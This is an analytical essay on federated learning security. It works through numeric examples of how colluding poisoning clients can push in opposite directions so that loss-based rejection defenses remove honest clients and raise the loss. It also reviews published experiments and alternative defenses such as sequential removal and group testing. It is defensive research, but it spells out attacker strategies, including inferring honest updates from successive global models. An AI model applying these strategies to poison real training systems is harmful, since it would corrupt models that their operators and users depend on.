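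Federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples, so a client's share of the total weight takes the place of h in the ratio. Ten identical clients with 9% of the weight each would again give a ratio of 91. If the server relies on clients to report how many examples they have, attackers could gain this kind of leverage by exaggerating their counts.

Hu and colleagues also measure harm differently from LFR. They use a prediction, which is linear in the model's coefficients, while LFR uses a loss, which is nonlinear. Under the unweighted mean, this difference determines whether the ranking can fail. If the goal were only to move the model as far as possible in one fixed direction by removing s clients, the server could rank clients by how far they deviate in the opposite direction and remove the top s. This would always give the best set of that size, because the deviations add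 up and the divisor n − s is the same for every set. The quadratic loss breaks this guarantee because its squared terms penalize a client with a large deviation when the server tests it alone, even if another client's opposite deviation would cancel most of it in the group.

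## How opposed attackers cancel and how removing some increases the damage

Single-client scores don't measure what happens when several clients leave together, and attackers who pull the model in opposite directions can exploit this. An example with ten clients and one parameter shows how.

### Ten clients, three of them hostile

The parameter starts at 0 and its best value is 1. Seven honest clients send +1, one attacker sends +9, and two attackers send −6. The mean is (7 + 9 − 12)/10 = 0.4, so the error is −0.6 and the loss is 0.18. The attackers' updates partly cancel because they differ from the best value by +8, −7 and −7, which sum to only −6.

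The server now runs LFR, removing each client in turn and averaging the other nine:

| Client removed | Mean of the other nine | Loss without the client | Loss impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One −6 attacker | 1.111 | 0.006 | +0.174 |
| One honest client | 0.333 | 0.222 | −0.042 |
| The +9 attacker | −0.556 | 1.210 | −1.030 |

The leave-one-out scores are exact. The mean is too low, and removing either −6 attacker almost corrects it. The +9 attacker looks like the most valuable client in the round, because without it the two −6 attackers would pull the mean below zero. Removing the +9 attacker raises the loss about 24 times as much as removing an honest client does.

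Suppose the server knows there are three attackers and sets c = 3. It rejects both −6 attackers and must reject one more client. The honest clients all score −0.042 and the +9 attacker scores −1.030, so the server rejects an honest client. Six updates of +1 and one of +9 remain. Their mean is 15/7, or about 2.14, and the loss is about 0.653, which is 3.6 times the loss before the defense acted.

| Clients removed | Mean of the rest | Loss |
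|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| One −6 attacker | 1.111 | 0.006 |
| Both −6 attackers | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both −6 attackers and one honest client | 2.143 | 0.653 |
| All three attackers | 1 | 0 |

Each −6 attacker's score was computed with the other −6 attacker still present, so it doesn't reflect the effect of removing both. Removing the first raises the mean by 0.71, from too low to slightly too high. Removing the second raises it by another 0.89, further from the best value. The two loss impacts add up to about +0.35, but the group impact of the pair is 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32.

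A defense amplifies an attack if it raises the loss. Hu and colleagues use "amplification" for a different, super-additive effect. A more cautious server with c = 4 does worse here. It also rejects a second honest client, and the loss reaches 0.889. Setting c = 1 would have cut the loss to 0.006, even though it underestimates the number of attackers.

Attackers who push in opposite directions do less damage under the plain mean. If all three had sent −6, the loss would have been 2.205 instead of 0.18, but LFR would have removed all three and reduced the loss to zero. So attackers do better to push the same way if they expect no defense, but to split up if they expect LFR.

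The ranking doesn't depend on the particular sizes. If the attackers move ten times as far from the best value, to +81, −69 and −69, every loss is 100 times as large, and the loss rises from 18 to about 65 when the server rejects three clients. Only a limit on the size of updates would cap the damage.

The result also holds when the honest clients differ. Suppose their updates range from 0.5 to 1.5 and still average 1. Their loss impacts then range from about −0.007 to −0.081, still between those of the two kinds of attacker. The third client rejected is now the honest one at 0.5, because the model is too low and this client raises it least. But once both −6 attackers are gone, the model is too high, and this client's low update would help lower it. The final loss is about 0.737.

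### Attackers that cancel completely

In the ten-client example, the attackers' pulls did not fully cancel. Suppose instead that eight honest clients send +1 and two attackers send +9 and −7. The attackers' updates differ from the best value of +1 by +8 and −8. These differences cancel, so the mean is (8 + 9 − 7)/10 = 1 and the loss is 0.

Removing the +9 attacker lowers the mean to 1/9, and removing the −7 attacker raises it to 17/9. Both are 0.889 away from the best value, so either removal raises the loss to about 0.395, and each attacker has a loss impact of −0.395. Removing an honest client does not change the loss, so each honest client has an impact of zero, and both attackers look more useful than any honest client.

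This follows from the formula for the loss impact under the mean, whose first term multiplies the model's error e by the client's deviation dᵢ. When the updates cancel so well that e = 0, the first term disappears and the loss impact is

−‖dᵢ‖²/(2(n − 1)²).

The score now depends only on the size of a client's deviation, not its direction, and a larger deviation gives a better score. The two attackers each score −64/162, or −0.395. The server therefore ranks clients by how unusual they are and rejects the most typical ones first. The individual comparisons are correct, because when a model is already at its best value, removing any client that deviates from the mean makes it worse, and the harm grows with the size of the deviation.

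An attacker can look helpful even when the cancellation is only partial. The dot product e·dᵢ is at most ‖e‖‖dᵢ‖, so the loss impact is negative for any client whose deviation is longer than 2(n − 1)‖e‖, regardless of its direction. If the honest clients all send the best value, e is the attackers' net pull divided by n. An attacker then looks helpful whenever its own pull is more than about twice the group's net pull.

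Suppose the second attacker sends −5 instead of −7. The attackers' pulls are then +8 and −6, which leaves a pull of +2 and a loss of 0.02. Their loss impacts are about −0.202 and −0.375, compared with −0.005 for an honest client, so the test rejects neither attacker. In the ten-client example, the leftover pull was −6 and the attackers sending −6 each pulled by only −7, so the test could still detect them.

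### When complete cancellation is an attack

Two updates that cancel completely do not harm the model, so attackers have no obvious reason to send them. In the example above, a server with c = 2 rejects two honest clients, and the mean of the other eight updates is (6 + 9 − 7)/8, which is still 1.

Opposed attackers can make money if the server pays clients by their leave-one-out scores. A client's score is its loss impact with the sign reversed, so each attacker scores +0.395 and each honest client scores zero. If the server shares 900 dollars in proportion to positive scores, the two attackers receive all of it, although the model would have been just as good without them. In the ten-client example, the +9 attacker would receive about 699 dollars and each honest client about 29.

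The pair harms the model only when one of the two attackers is missing. If the −7 attacker drops out, the mean of the remaining nine updates is 17/9 and the loss is 0.395. But if the server runs LFR on those nine updates, it rejects the remaining attacker, whose loss impact is the full 0.395. The dropout therefore does damage only if the server tests one set of clients and trains on another. This could happen if an update is lost between the test and the final aggregation, or if the server tests clients only occasionally and trusts those with good records between tests.

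*Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) lists alternating attacks among the known forms of collusion. In these attacks, hostile clients behave well for a while to build a reputation or to get past detectors that look at a client's history. A cancelling pair could build a better record than honest clients, at least when the record consists of leave-one-out scores.

The attackers' updates may also cancel only in the parameters that affect the validation loss. Suppose the model has two parameters, and the validation loss depends only on the first. The best values are 1 and 0, and eight honest clients send (1, 0). Two attackers send (9, 5) and (−7, 5). Their errors cancel in the first parameter but add in the second, so the mean of all ten updates is (1, 1). The validation loss is 0, but the second parameter is wrong by 1, which adds 0.5 to the loss on examples that depend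 on it.

Here the cancellation makes the test protect the attackers. If both attackers had sent (1, 5), all ten clients would have had a loss impact of zero, and a server rejecting two at random would have missed both attackers about 62% of the time. By opposing each other in the first parameter, the attackers ensure that the server rejects two honest clients instead. This raises the second parameter to 10/8 = 1.25 and the hidden loss to about 0.78, while the validation loss stays at zero. A backdoor, which a leave-one-out test already struggles to detect, has the same structure.

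### Deliberate and accidental opposition

Most published colluding attacks use nearly identical updates rather than opposed ones, and *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this similarity as their core idea. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* considers fake clients that add offsetting disturbances to their updates, but they do this to look less alike to a similarity test. In the paper's experiment, comparing only the features that matter to the model defeated this attack. The ten-client result therefore describes what attackers could do, and was derived rather than observed.

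Unrelated attackers can also oppose each other without planning to, when they happen to want different things. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) presents this as an advantage, because uncoordinated bad updates are likely to cancel each other to some extent. This is true when the server takes a plain mean of the updates. If 20 attackers each push a parameter by the same amount in a random direction, their combined push is typically about 4.5 times that of one attacker, compared with 20 times if they all pushed in the same direction.

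The same paper holds that irrational colluders can disrupt learning only if they supply most of the updates and push in the same direction. That claim rests on the assumption that the server can detect bad updates. The ten-client example is a counterexample when LFR is the detector, because the loss ends up at 0.653 even though only three of the ten clients are attackers and they push in different directions.

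LFR can also increase the damage when attackers oppose each other by accident. Suppose three unrelated attackers each push the parameter 7 units away from the best value, up or down at random. One time in four, they all push the same way, and LFR with c = 3 removes them. Otherwise, they split two to one. If one sends +8 and two send −6, the loss is 0.245 without LFR. LFR rejects the two that sent −6 and one honest client, which raises the loss to 0.5.

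This overstates the danger, though, because with a single parameter every attacker lies on the same line. Two random directions in a model with a million parameters are almost exactly at right angles, and attackers at right angles neither cancel nor reinforce each other. If three of ten clients are such attackers, each 7 units from the best model, the loss is 0.735, and the loss impact is about +0.130 for each attacker and −0.172 for each honest client. LFR rejects all three attackers and leaves no error. Accidental opposition is therefore a problem only when unrelated attackers target the same parameters.

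Opposed attackers sometimes cancel each other out. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Infighting in the Dark* that independent attackers who plant backdoors with different targets interfere with one another, so only the dominant one succeeds.

Opposed attackers who don't coordinate are not always less damaging than a single attacker. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri study "dictator" clients, which try to erase everyone else's influence on the model. Each dictator works out what the others contributed in the previous round and subtracts it. When one of five clients was a dictator and each client held two MNIST digits, the final model correctly classified between 93% and 100% of the dictator's own digits and none of the others.

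When all five clients tried this at once, the loss rose steeply on every client's data. Each client's contribution was added to the model once and then subtracted by the four other clients, so the model moved three times as far backward as the contributions alone would have moved it forward. The clients were working against each other without any coordination. The server in that experiment added up the updates without testing them, so the result is not evidence about LFR, but it is a reason not to assume that attackers who work against each other are harmless.

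### What the attackers have to know

Deliberate cancellation takes more planning than sending near-copies of one harmful update. The attackers need different updates that cancel each other, so each device must know which update to send and which other devices are taking part. This adds little work for someone who already controls all the devices from one program, but more for separate organizations.

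The attackers also have to know roughly what the honest clients will send, since their own updates cancel around that value. Fang and colleagues distinguish between full knowledge, where the attacker sees the data and models of every client, and partial knowledge, where it sees only those on the devices it controls. They consider full knowledge of limited use in practice and test it to find an upper bound on the threat. Researchers still often assume it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), for example, compares four attacks that could read the updates of all genuine clients.

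Attackers may not need to see those updates, because the server sends out the new global model after each round. A client can subtract one global model from the next to recover the combined update of the round between them. This is how the dictators of Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri learn what to erase. They need the server's learning rate (the factor by which it multiplies the combined update), but they can estimate it by sending one enormous update and seeing how far the model moves. The recovered update is always one round old, which matters little unless updates are changing quickly, as they can in early training.

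How accurate does the estimate have to be? In the ten-client example, keep the attackers at +9, −6 and −6, and let b be both the value that the seven honest clients send and the best value of the parameter. The attackers planned for b = 1. Working through the loss impacts for other values gives this:

- If b is above 0, the −6 attackers score higher than the honest clients, so the server with c = 3 still rejects both of them and one honest client.
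- Before the rejection, the error has size (3 + 3b)/10. Afterward it is (9 − b)/7.
- The second error is larger than the first as long as b is below about 2.2.

The defense increases the loss for any b between 0 and about 2.2. The loss grows about sevenfold at b = 0.5 and by less than a quarter at b = 2. The attackers can misjudge the honest value by its full size in either direction and still do some damage. This margin is wide because their updates are so large. Attackers who kept their updates close to the honest ones to stay within a size limit would need a much better estimate.

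The attackers also need to know that the server averages the updates and rejects them based on their effect on the loss. Under the coordinate-wise median, the original ten updates would give exactly 1. Secrecy about the rule offers little protection, however. Fang and colleagues point out that a provider may publish its aggregation rule to earn users' trust.

### Whether the server selects them together

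Cancellation works only among clients in the same round, so random sampling breaks up small groups of attackers.

Suppose the server selects each client independently with probability 10%. Two given attackers can cancel only when both are selected, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of rounds. Exactly one of them is selected, with no partner to cancel its update, in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of rounds, and neither is selected in the remaining 81%. Three attackers with fixed roles, like those in the ten-client example, are all selected in only one round out of 1,000.

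LFR can easily catch an attacker who is selected without its partner and still sends +9. But a client knows it has been selected when it receives the model. If the attackers can talk to each other before they reply, one whose partner is missing can send an honest update and wait for a later round. Sampling then gives the attackers fewer chances to attack but doesn't expose them.

The number of attackers matters more than the sampling rate. Shejwalkar and colleagues test at most 1% compromised clients, with 25 to 50 clients per round drawn from populations of 1,000 to 34,000. With 1% of clients compromised and 50 selected per round, roughly 9% of rounds contain two or more attackers. *RoFL* (2021) also considers it unlikely that an attacker could keep control of a large fraction of each round.

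*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* uses very different numbers in its main setup, with 1,200 genuine clients, 240 fake ones, and 10% of all clients selected per round. Each round therefore has 144 clients, of which 24 are fake on average. The fake clients don't need fixed partners, because whichever ones are selected can divide the roles among themselves.

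With that many attackers, sampling makes defense harder for the server instead, because the number of attackers varies from round to round. If the server sets c to the average of 24, slightly under half of the rounds will contain more attackers than it can reject. If the remaining attackers all push the model in the same direction, removing the attackers that would have cancelled them makes the model worse. The server could raise c, but it would then reject more honest clients in the other rounds.

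*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyzes the extreme case, in which a server samples so few clients that hostile ones form a majority in some rounds and training may fail to converge. It derives how large the sample must be to keep the number of hostile clients below a chosen bound with a chosen probability. A server using LFR needs such a guarantee for c, but the defense can make the model worse even when c is exactly right, as it did in the ten-client example with c = 3.

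When every client takes part in every round, as in cross-silo training, colluding attackers are always selected together. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri assume full participation in most of their experiments, but they also tried dropping one random client per round. Two cooperating dictators still shut out the other three clients completely, though the model's accuracy on the dictators' own digits fell from about 88% for each to 84% and 82%. Dropping one of the five clients is mild compared with 10% sampling, where nine in ten are absent. These attackers also cooperate by erasing other clients' work, not by opposing each other.

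Someone inside the company that makes the app could control a large share of the clients, but Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that such a person could probably control the server too, and would then not need to fool its tests. Deliberate cancellation, like other kinds of collusion, is most likely in a fairly small system with open enrollment.

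## What experiments show about rejection by loss impact

Fang and colleagues tested ERR and LFR in full training runs when they introduced the two defenses. In half of the attack cases they tried, the defense raised the error rate. None of their attackers tried to make their updates cancel one another.

### The original experiment

The clients trained a logistic regression model to recognize MNIST digits. This simple classifier computes a weighted sum of an image's pixels for each possible digit. Of the 100 clients, 20 were attackers, who could not see the honest clients' data or updates. Training ran for 500 rounds, and in each round every client took one step of stochastic gradient descent on 32 images. The honest clients' data differed moderately, since about half of a typical client's images showed the same digit. The server used 100 validation images, and the error rates are averages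 over 50 runs.

The attackers designed their updates to defeat either Krum or the trimmed mean, and the server did not always use the rule they had prepared for. These are the error rates that Fang and colleagues report on the test images:

| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no defense | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
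| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

LFR worked best when the server used the trimmed mean and the attack was designed for that rule. It lowered the error rate from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as without attackers. LFR did poorly when the server used Krum and the attack was designed for Krum, probably because near-identical attackers mask one another under that rule. Union lowered the error rate further in that case, to 0.48, perhaps because it can reject more clients and so removed more of the attackers.

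### When the defense raised the error

The table has 18 results for a defense under attack. Compared with no defense, the error rate was higher in nine, lower in eight and unchanged in one.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Fang and colleagues report results for the six undefended combinations of rule and attack twice in the paper, and the two sets of values differ by up to 0.02. Five of the nine increases exceed 0.02. The largest came from ERR, which raised the median's error rate under the trimmed-mean attack from 0.19 to 0.25. LFR's increases were smaller. Under the Krum attack, it raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.15 to 0.18 and the median's from 0.17 to 0.20.

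Fang and colleagues say the increases may occur because the defenses remove honest clients. This is plausible but probably incomplete. If the server kept c at 20 in the runs without attackers, it rejected at least 20 honest clients per round, yet none of the defenses changed the error rate. So losing 20 honest clients seems to do little harm by itself. The attackers who stay are more likely to cause the harm, because they make up a larger share of the remaining clients. If all 20 rejected clients are honest, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 25%, and Fang and colleagues find that the attacks generally do more damage as this share grows. This remains an inference because the paper reports only final error rates, not which clients the server rejected.

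None of this is evidence of cancellation, because the attackers all pushed the model in the same direction. A server can also reject honest clients for reasons unrelated to opposing attackers, and the trimmed mean is a simple example.

Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1, four honest clients send 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2, and an attacker sends −6. The server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 0.933. If it leaves out the attacker, it drops 0.8 and 1.2 and gets 1. If it leaves out the honest client at 0.8, it drops −6 and 1.2 and also gets 1. The attacker and this honest client therefore have the same loss impact, so a server with c = 1 can't use it to choose which of them to reject.

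With thousands of parameters, such ties usually break, because an honest client rarely has the lowest value in all of them, while an attacker can be at the harmful extreme in every one. The attack designed for the trimmed mean places each parameter near or beyond the estimated edge of the honest range, which may be why LFR detected those attackers so easily.

### What 100 validation images can measure

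ERR did much worse than LFR against the trimmed-mean attack. The error rate was 0.21 under ERR and 0.12 under LFR with the trimmed mean, and 0.25 and 0.13 with the median. A likely reason is that removing one client usually doesn't change the error rate on only 100 images, so many clients tie under ERR.

Suppose that removing any one client changes the model's answer on 0.2% of all digit images. The chance that none of the 100 validation images is affected is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. About 82 of the 100 clients then have an error rate impact of exactly zero. If the other 18 split evenly, nine appear harmful and nine appear helpful. A server with c = 20 rejects the nine that appear harmful and must pick 11 more from the 82 tied clients. If it picks at random and a fifth of the tied clients are hostile, about nine of those 11 will be honest.

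With 10,000 validation images, the same removal would change about 20 answers, and far fewer clients would tie. LFR avoids most ties even with 100 images, but its scores still depend on which images the server drew. A set of 100 has only about ten images of each digit, so a few badly written 4s could affect how the server ranks clients whose data are mostly 4s.

Fang and colleagues used only one size of validation set for these defenses. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it.

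### Later tests

In 2020, the survey *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* tested a similar defense, which compares the model's accuracy with and without each client. The attackers all wanted the model to read 4s as 7s, and each doubled the size of its update. Ten of the 1,000 clients took part in each round. When 20% of all clients were attackers, the accuracy test performed about as well as Krum and the median. At 40%, the accuracy test and Krum still gave good protection, but the median did badly.

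These conditions were easier for a leave-one-out test than those of Fang and colleagues. With ten clients in a round, each has a tenth of the weight, so removing one changes the model's answers more. The attack also raised the error on ordinary 4s, which a validation set contains. Still, with 40% of the clients hostile, attackers would have been a majority in about one round in six. The good result at that share fits the earlier calculation that, when the server averages the updates, a validation set can expose attackers who push the same way even if they outnumber the honest clients.

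More recently, *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) included the combination of ERR and LFR among the defenses it tested against membership inference, a privacy attack meant to reveal whether a particular record is in another client's training data. The attacker trains on the record with a wrong label. If an honest client has the same record with the right label, that client's updates counteract the error, and the model keeps classifying the record correctly. To avoid detection, the attacker mixes in the effect of correctly labeled examples.

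In the default setup, one of ten clients was hostile, and 80% of the clients took part in each round. When clients had similar data, the attacker's guesses on Texas hospital discharge records were 89.7% correct under plain averaging and 93.0% correct with ERR and LFR. When their data differed, the figures were 89.7% and 95.0%. Mo and colleagues tried five attacks with both similar and differing client data. The attacker did better against the defense than against plain averaging in seven of the ten comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one.

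Most of the differences are small, and they measure privacy rather than the model's error. But they point to the same risk of rejecting the wrong clients. An attacker whose update barely raises the validation loss can pass the test while an honest client fails it, which gives the attacker a larger share of the average. Mo and colleagues found that a single attacker generally did worse as the number of clients grew from 8 to 30, so a larger share probably helps the attacker. With only one attacker, cancellation between attackers can't explain the result.

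Other recent experiments tested different methods that also use the server's data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tested a method that groups clients by loss, using ten clients, half of them hostile. When the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% without an attack, while the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 1.9%. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tested Zeno, an older method that uses server data, with 20% of clients hostile. Zeno averaged 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five attacks, compared with 79.9% for the best existing method without such data. These results are evidence that trusted data can help a server find attackers, but they provide little evidence about leave-one-out scores, which neither method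 uses.

*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (2025) repeats the objection that LFR needs to know the number of attackers, and adds that the server keeps no record that would let a client check why it was rejected. Its running-time comparison omits the original LFR but includes FedVal, a related defense, which took about 670 seconds, compared with 485 for a system that didn't check its clients.

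### How far the results carry

Experiments often make defenses look better than they are. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers proposing defenses and identified six common pitfalls in their experiments. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, and models trained on it are hard to damage. About 40% used simple attacks such as swapping labels.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* reports that, without any attackers, using Krum instead of the mean lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by seven points on CIFAR-10.

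Fang and colleagues tried strong attacks on MNIST and other data, but they tested ERR and LFR only on MNIST. The trimmed-mean attack, which LFR stopped completely, had raised the error rate on MNIST from 0.12 to 0.23. On images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, with a neural network instead of logistic regression, the same kind of attack raised it from 0.17 to 0.69. The MNIST result doesn't show whether LFR would have stopped that attack too. The defenses' failures on MNIST are more informative than their successes, since a defense that fails on an easy dataset is unlikely to do better on a hard one.

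Khan and colleagues also list slow-converging algorithms among the pitfalls, and each client in Fang and colleagues' experiment took only one training step per round. When clients took more steps, the median's error rate fell both with and without an attack. The attacks may therefore have looked stronger than they would under federated averaging, where clients usually take many steps.

A bigger limitation is that the attackers tailored their attacks to the aggregation rule, not to ERR or LFR. None of these experiments includes colluding attackers who split into opposed groups. Fang and colleagues also combined rejection only with Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, whereas the ten-client example uses the plain mean.

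The same calculation works at the size of their experiment. Suppose 80 honest clients send +1, the best value is 1, the server averages the updates, and LFR removes c = 20 clients. If all 20 attackers send −6, the loss is 0.98, and LFR removes all of them, which brings the loss to zero. If 12 attackers send −6 and eight send +9, the mean is 0.8 and the loss is only 0.02. LFR then removes the 12 attackers at −6 and eight honest clients. The mean rises to 1.8 and the loss to 0.32, 16 times the loss before rejection. With a trimmed mean that drops 20 values from each end, the parameter would stay at 1 under either attack, so a test of cancellation would have to include the plain mean.

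Such a test could use real data and change only how the attackers divide their updates between the two directions. It would need to record which clients the server rejects and the validation loss just before and after each rejection. A final error rate is not enough, because ties or the rejection of honest clients with unusual data could also raise it.

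## Retesting after each removal and testing groups

LFR scores every client against the full set and then removes several at once. The server could instead reject only the client with the highest loss impact, recompute the scores of the remaining clients, and repeat. To remove 20 of 100 clients this way, it has to evaluate 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 reduced models instead of 100. The extra evaluations are feasible because no client has to train again.

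### Sequential removal in the ten-client example

The first step is the same as before. The server rejects one of the −6 attackers, and the loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.006. The other −6 attacker had the same score of +0.174, but this changes once the server recomputes it:

| Client removed next | Mean of the other eight | Loss | New loss impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest client | 1.125 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
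| The +9 attacker | 0.125 | 0.383 | −0.377 |
| The other −6 attacker | 2 | 0.5 | −0.494 |

Every further removal raises the loss. A server that stops here ends with a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.653 under LFR. A server that must reject three clients rejects two honest ones and ends at about 0.010, still far below the original 0.18.

The version that stops can't amplify an attack's effect on the validation loss, because it only makes removals that lower that loss. It can still raise the error on other data if the validation set is small or unrepresentative.

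Both versions keep the +9 attacker and one −6 attacker, whose updates nearly cancel. A low loss this round is therefore poor evidence that the remaining clients are honest. The problem is larger in the 100-client calculation, where 12 attackers send −6 and eight send +9. Sequential removal rejects three of the −6 attackers, which lowers the loss from 0.02 to about 0.00005. It then stops, leaving 17 of the 20 attackers in training. With a quota of 20, it would go on to reject 17 honest clients.

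The remaining loss isn't always small, either. If the three attackers in the ten-client example move ten times as far from the best value, sequential removal lowers the loss from 18 to 0.617 and stops there, although removing all three would bring it to zero. When two attackers' updates cancel completely, sequential removal stops before rejecting anyone. This avoids LFR's mistake of rejecting honest clients, but it leaves any damage the pair does in parameters that don't affect the validation loss.

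### What rescoring achieves in regression

Hu and colleagues study the same procedure for finding influential data points and call it the "adaptive greedy algorithm". It refits the model after each removal and scores the remaining points again. They credit it to a 2021 paper by Kuschnig and colleagues and prove that it can solve the cancellation problem that makes one-pass ranking fail.

The proof covers regressions with two stray points, as did their earlier result on cancellation. If the more influential stray belongs to the best set of at most two points, the adaptive algorithm finds that set. It succeeds because, after the first removal, a point's new score has the same sign as the actual effect of removing it.

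In the earlier five-point example, one-pass ranking removes both strays and raises the prediction by about 0.46. The adaptive algorithm removes the left stray first. Removing the right one would then lower the prediction, so it removes the good point at x = −1 instead. The prediction rises by about 1.37 in total, the most that removing any pair can achieve. The algorithm selects the most influential pair, as intended, but this means keeping one stray and discarding a good point, so in regression, as in federated learning, the set with the most influence can differ from the set of bad points.

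Hu and colleagues also compared the two methods on three datasets, using linear regression on the strength of concrete, logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network on MNIST. The adaptive algorithm did better on all three at every set size they tried, both in average effect and in the share of test cases where it beat the one-pass ranking. The network required a lot of computation because they averaged over five trained copies and had to retrain after removals, so they used approximations to reduce it.

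The adaptive algorithm can still fail because it never takes back a removal. Hu and colleagues prove that it fails with clusters of identical points, as one-pass ranking does, because it starts by removing points from the wrong cluster. They also restrict the cancellation theorem to sets of two, partly because it isn't clear how to define cancellation for larger sets.

### An exact search for the most influential set

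Konrad and Kuschnig avoid the problem of early mistakes with an algorithm that chooses the whole set again at each step. It works when the effect of removing a set can be written as a ratio of two sums, as it can for the slope of a regression line.

Each point has a weight w, which is its horizontal position times its vertical distance from the fitted line, and a cost c, which is its squared position. (If the regression has other variables, the algorithm first adjusts for them.) Removing a set lowers the slope by the sum of the removed weights divided by the sum of the remaining costs. The search for the best set of k points then goes as follows:

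1. Start with a guess η for the largest possible change, such as zero.
2. Score every point as w + ηc and take the k highest.
3. Calculate the actual change from removing that set, and use it as the new guess.
4. Repeat until the set stays the same.

Suppose k = 2 and there are five points. Points A and B each have a weight of 2 and a cost of 4, points C and D each have a weight of 4 and a cost of 0.5, and the fifth has a weight of −12 and a cost of 1. With η = 0, the search picks C and D, whose removal changes the slope by 8/9 (about 0.89). With η = 0.89, A and B each score about 5.6 and C and D each score about 4.4, so the search switches to A and B, whose removal changes the slope by 4/2 = 2. With η = 2, it picks A and B again and stops. The adaptive algorithm would remove C or D first, because each has a larger effect alone, and the best pair it could then reach changes the slope by only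 about 1.09.

The search is exact because a set beats the current guess η only if the total weight of the points it removes exceeds η times the total cost of the points it keeps. The difference between these two amounts is a sum of one score per removed point, minus a constant, so sorting the points by score finds the best set for each guess. Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against full enumeration in more than 10,000 simulations for each of several designs, and it always found the best set. It needed at most six rounds in tests with up to a million points.

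They also used it on data from seven trials of small loans. In the trial from Mongolia, an early choice locked the adaptive algorithm into a much worse sequence of removals. In most of their other data, the adaptive algorithm came close to the largest possible effect, but often with a different set of points. This is a risk for an operator trying to identify hostile clients, because the wrong set can produce a nearly optimal result.

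A server could use this search to find the set of clients whose removal moves any one parameter furthest. Under federated averaging, the change in the parameter is a ratio of the same form, whose denominator is one minus the removed clients' share of the total weight. But a defense needs the set whose removal brings the model closest to the best value. With a single parameter and equal weights, this means finding s of the n clients whose deviations add up to (n − s) times the error. That is a version of the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

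Neural networks add a further difficulty because their loss is a nonlinear function of many parameters. Konrad and Kuschnig list nonlinear and vector-valued targets among the cases that may need approximations or a different method. Their guarantee of an exact answer does not cover the loss that LFR measures.

### Testing every set

With ten clients, the server can test every set, including all 45 pairs and 120 triples. In the ten-client example, testing pairs does not identify the attackers. Removing any two of the three attackers leaves a loss of 0.383 or 0.5, which is worse than removing nobody. The best pair to remove is a −6 attacker and an honest client, which leaves a loss of 0.008, but removing that attacker alone is better. Among the triples, only removing the three attackers brings the loss to zero.

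The next-best triples, each with one −6 attacker and two honest clients, leave a loss of only 0.010. This small gap can disappear when honest updates vary. Suppose the honest updates are evenly spaced from 0.6 to 1.6, so their average is 1.1, while the best value is still 1. Removing all three attackers leaves a loss of 0.005, but removing one −6 attacker and the two highest honest clients leaves about 0.0045, so even an exhaustive search picks the wrong triple. The search selects the set with the lowest validation loss, and when there are many sets, some will have a low loss by luck.

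The number of possible sets of attackers also grows quickly. With 15 hospitals and at most five attackers, there are 4,943 sets, which a server could test. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, there are about 5 × 10²⁰, and testing one per microsecond would take about 17 million years.

### Group testing with FedGT

Group testing needs far fewer tests. It dates from a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman and works like a blood test on pooled samples. A negative result clears everyone in the pool at once. If each person is in several pools, the pattern of results can indicate who is infected.

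*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated learning. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each, so it obtains each group's combined model but no client's own model. It tests every group model for signs of an attack, then infers from the results which clients are hostile and trains without them.

A small design from the paper has five clients, with clients 1, 2 and 4 in one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 in the other. If only the first group tests positive, and the tests are reliable, then client 1, client 4 or both must be attackers. If both groups test positive, the cause could be client 2 alone or one client from each group. More groups, with well-chosen overlaps, reduce this ambiguity. Xhemrishi and colleagues take their designs from error-correcting codes, which solve the similar problem of locating errors from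 a few checks.

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. The server measured how well each group's model did on 100 validation examples and reduced part of the model's weights to a single number that captured the largest differences between groups. It then clustered the groups by these two values and treated the best-performing cluster as clean and every other group as containing an attacker. A decoder calculated how likely each client was to be hostile, assuming that 5% of tests give the wrong answer. One version of the decoder flags clients above a threshold, and the other estimates the number of attackers and flags that many clients.

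These results are for CIFAR-10 with five attackers among the 15 clients. The attackers labeled horses as deer in the first attack and shifted every label by one in the second.

| Defense | Horses classified as deer | Accuracy, first attack | Accuracy, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Geometric median | 25.2% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
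| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
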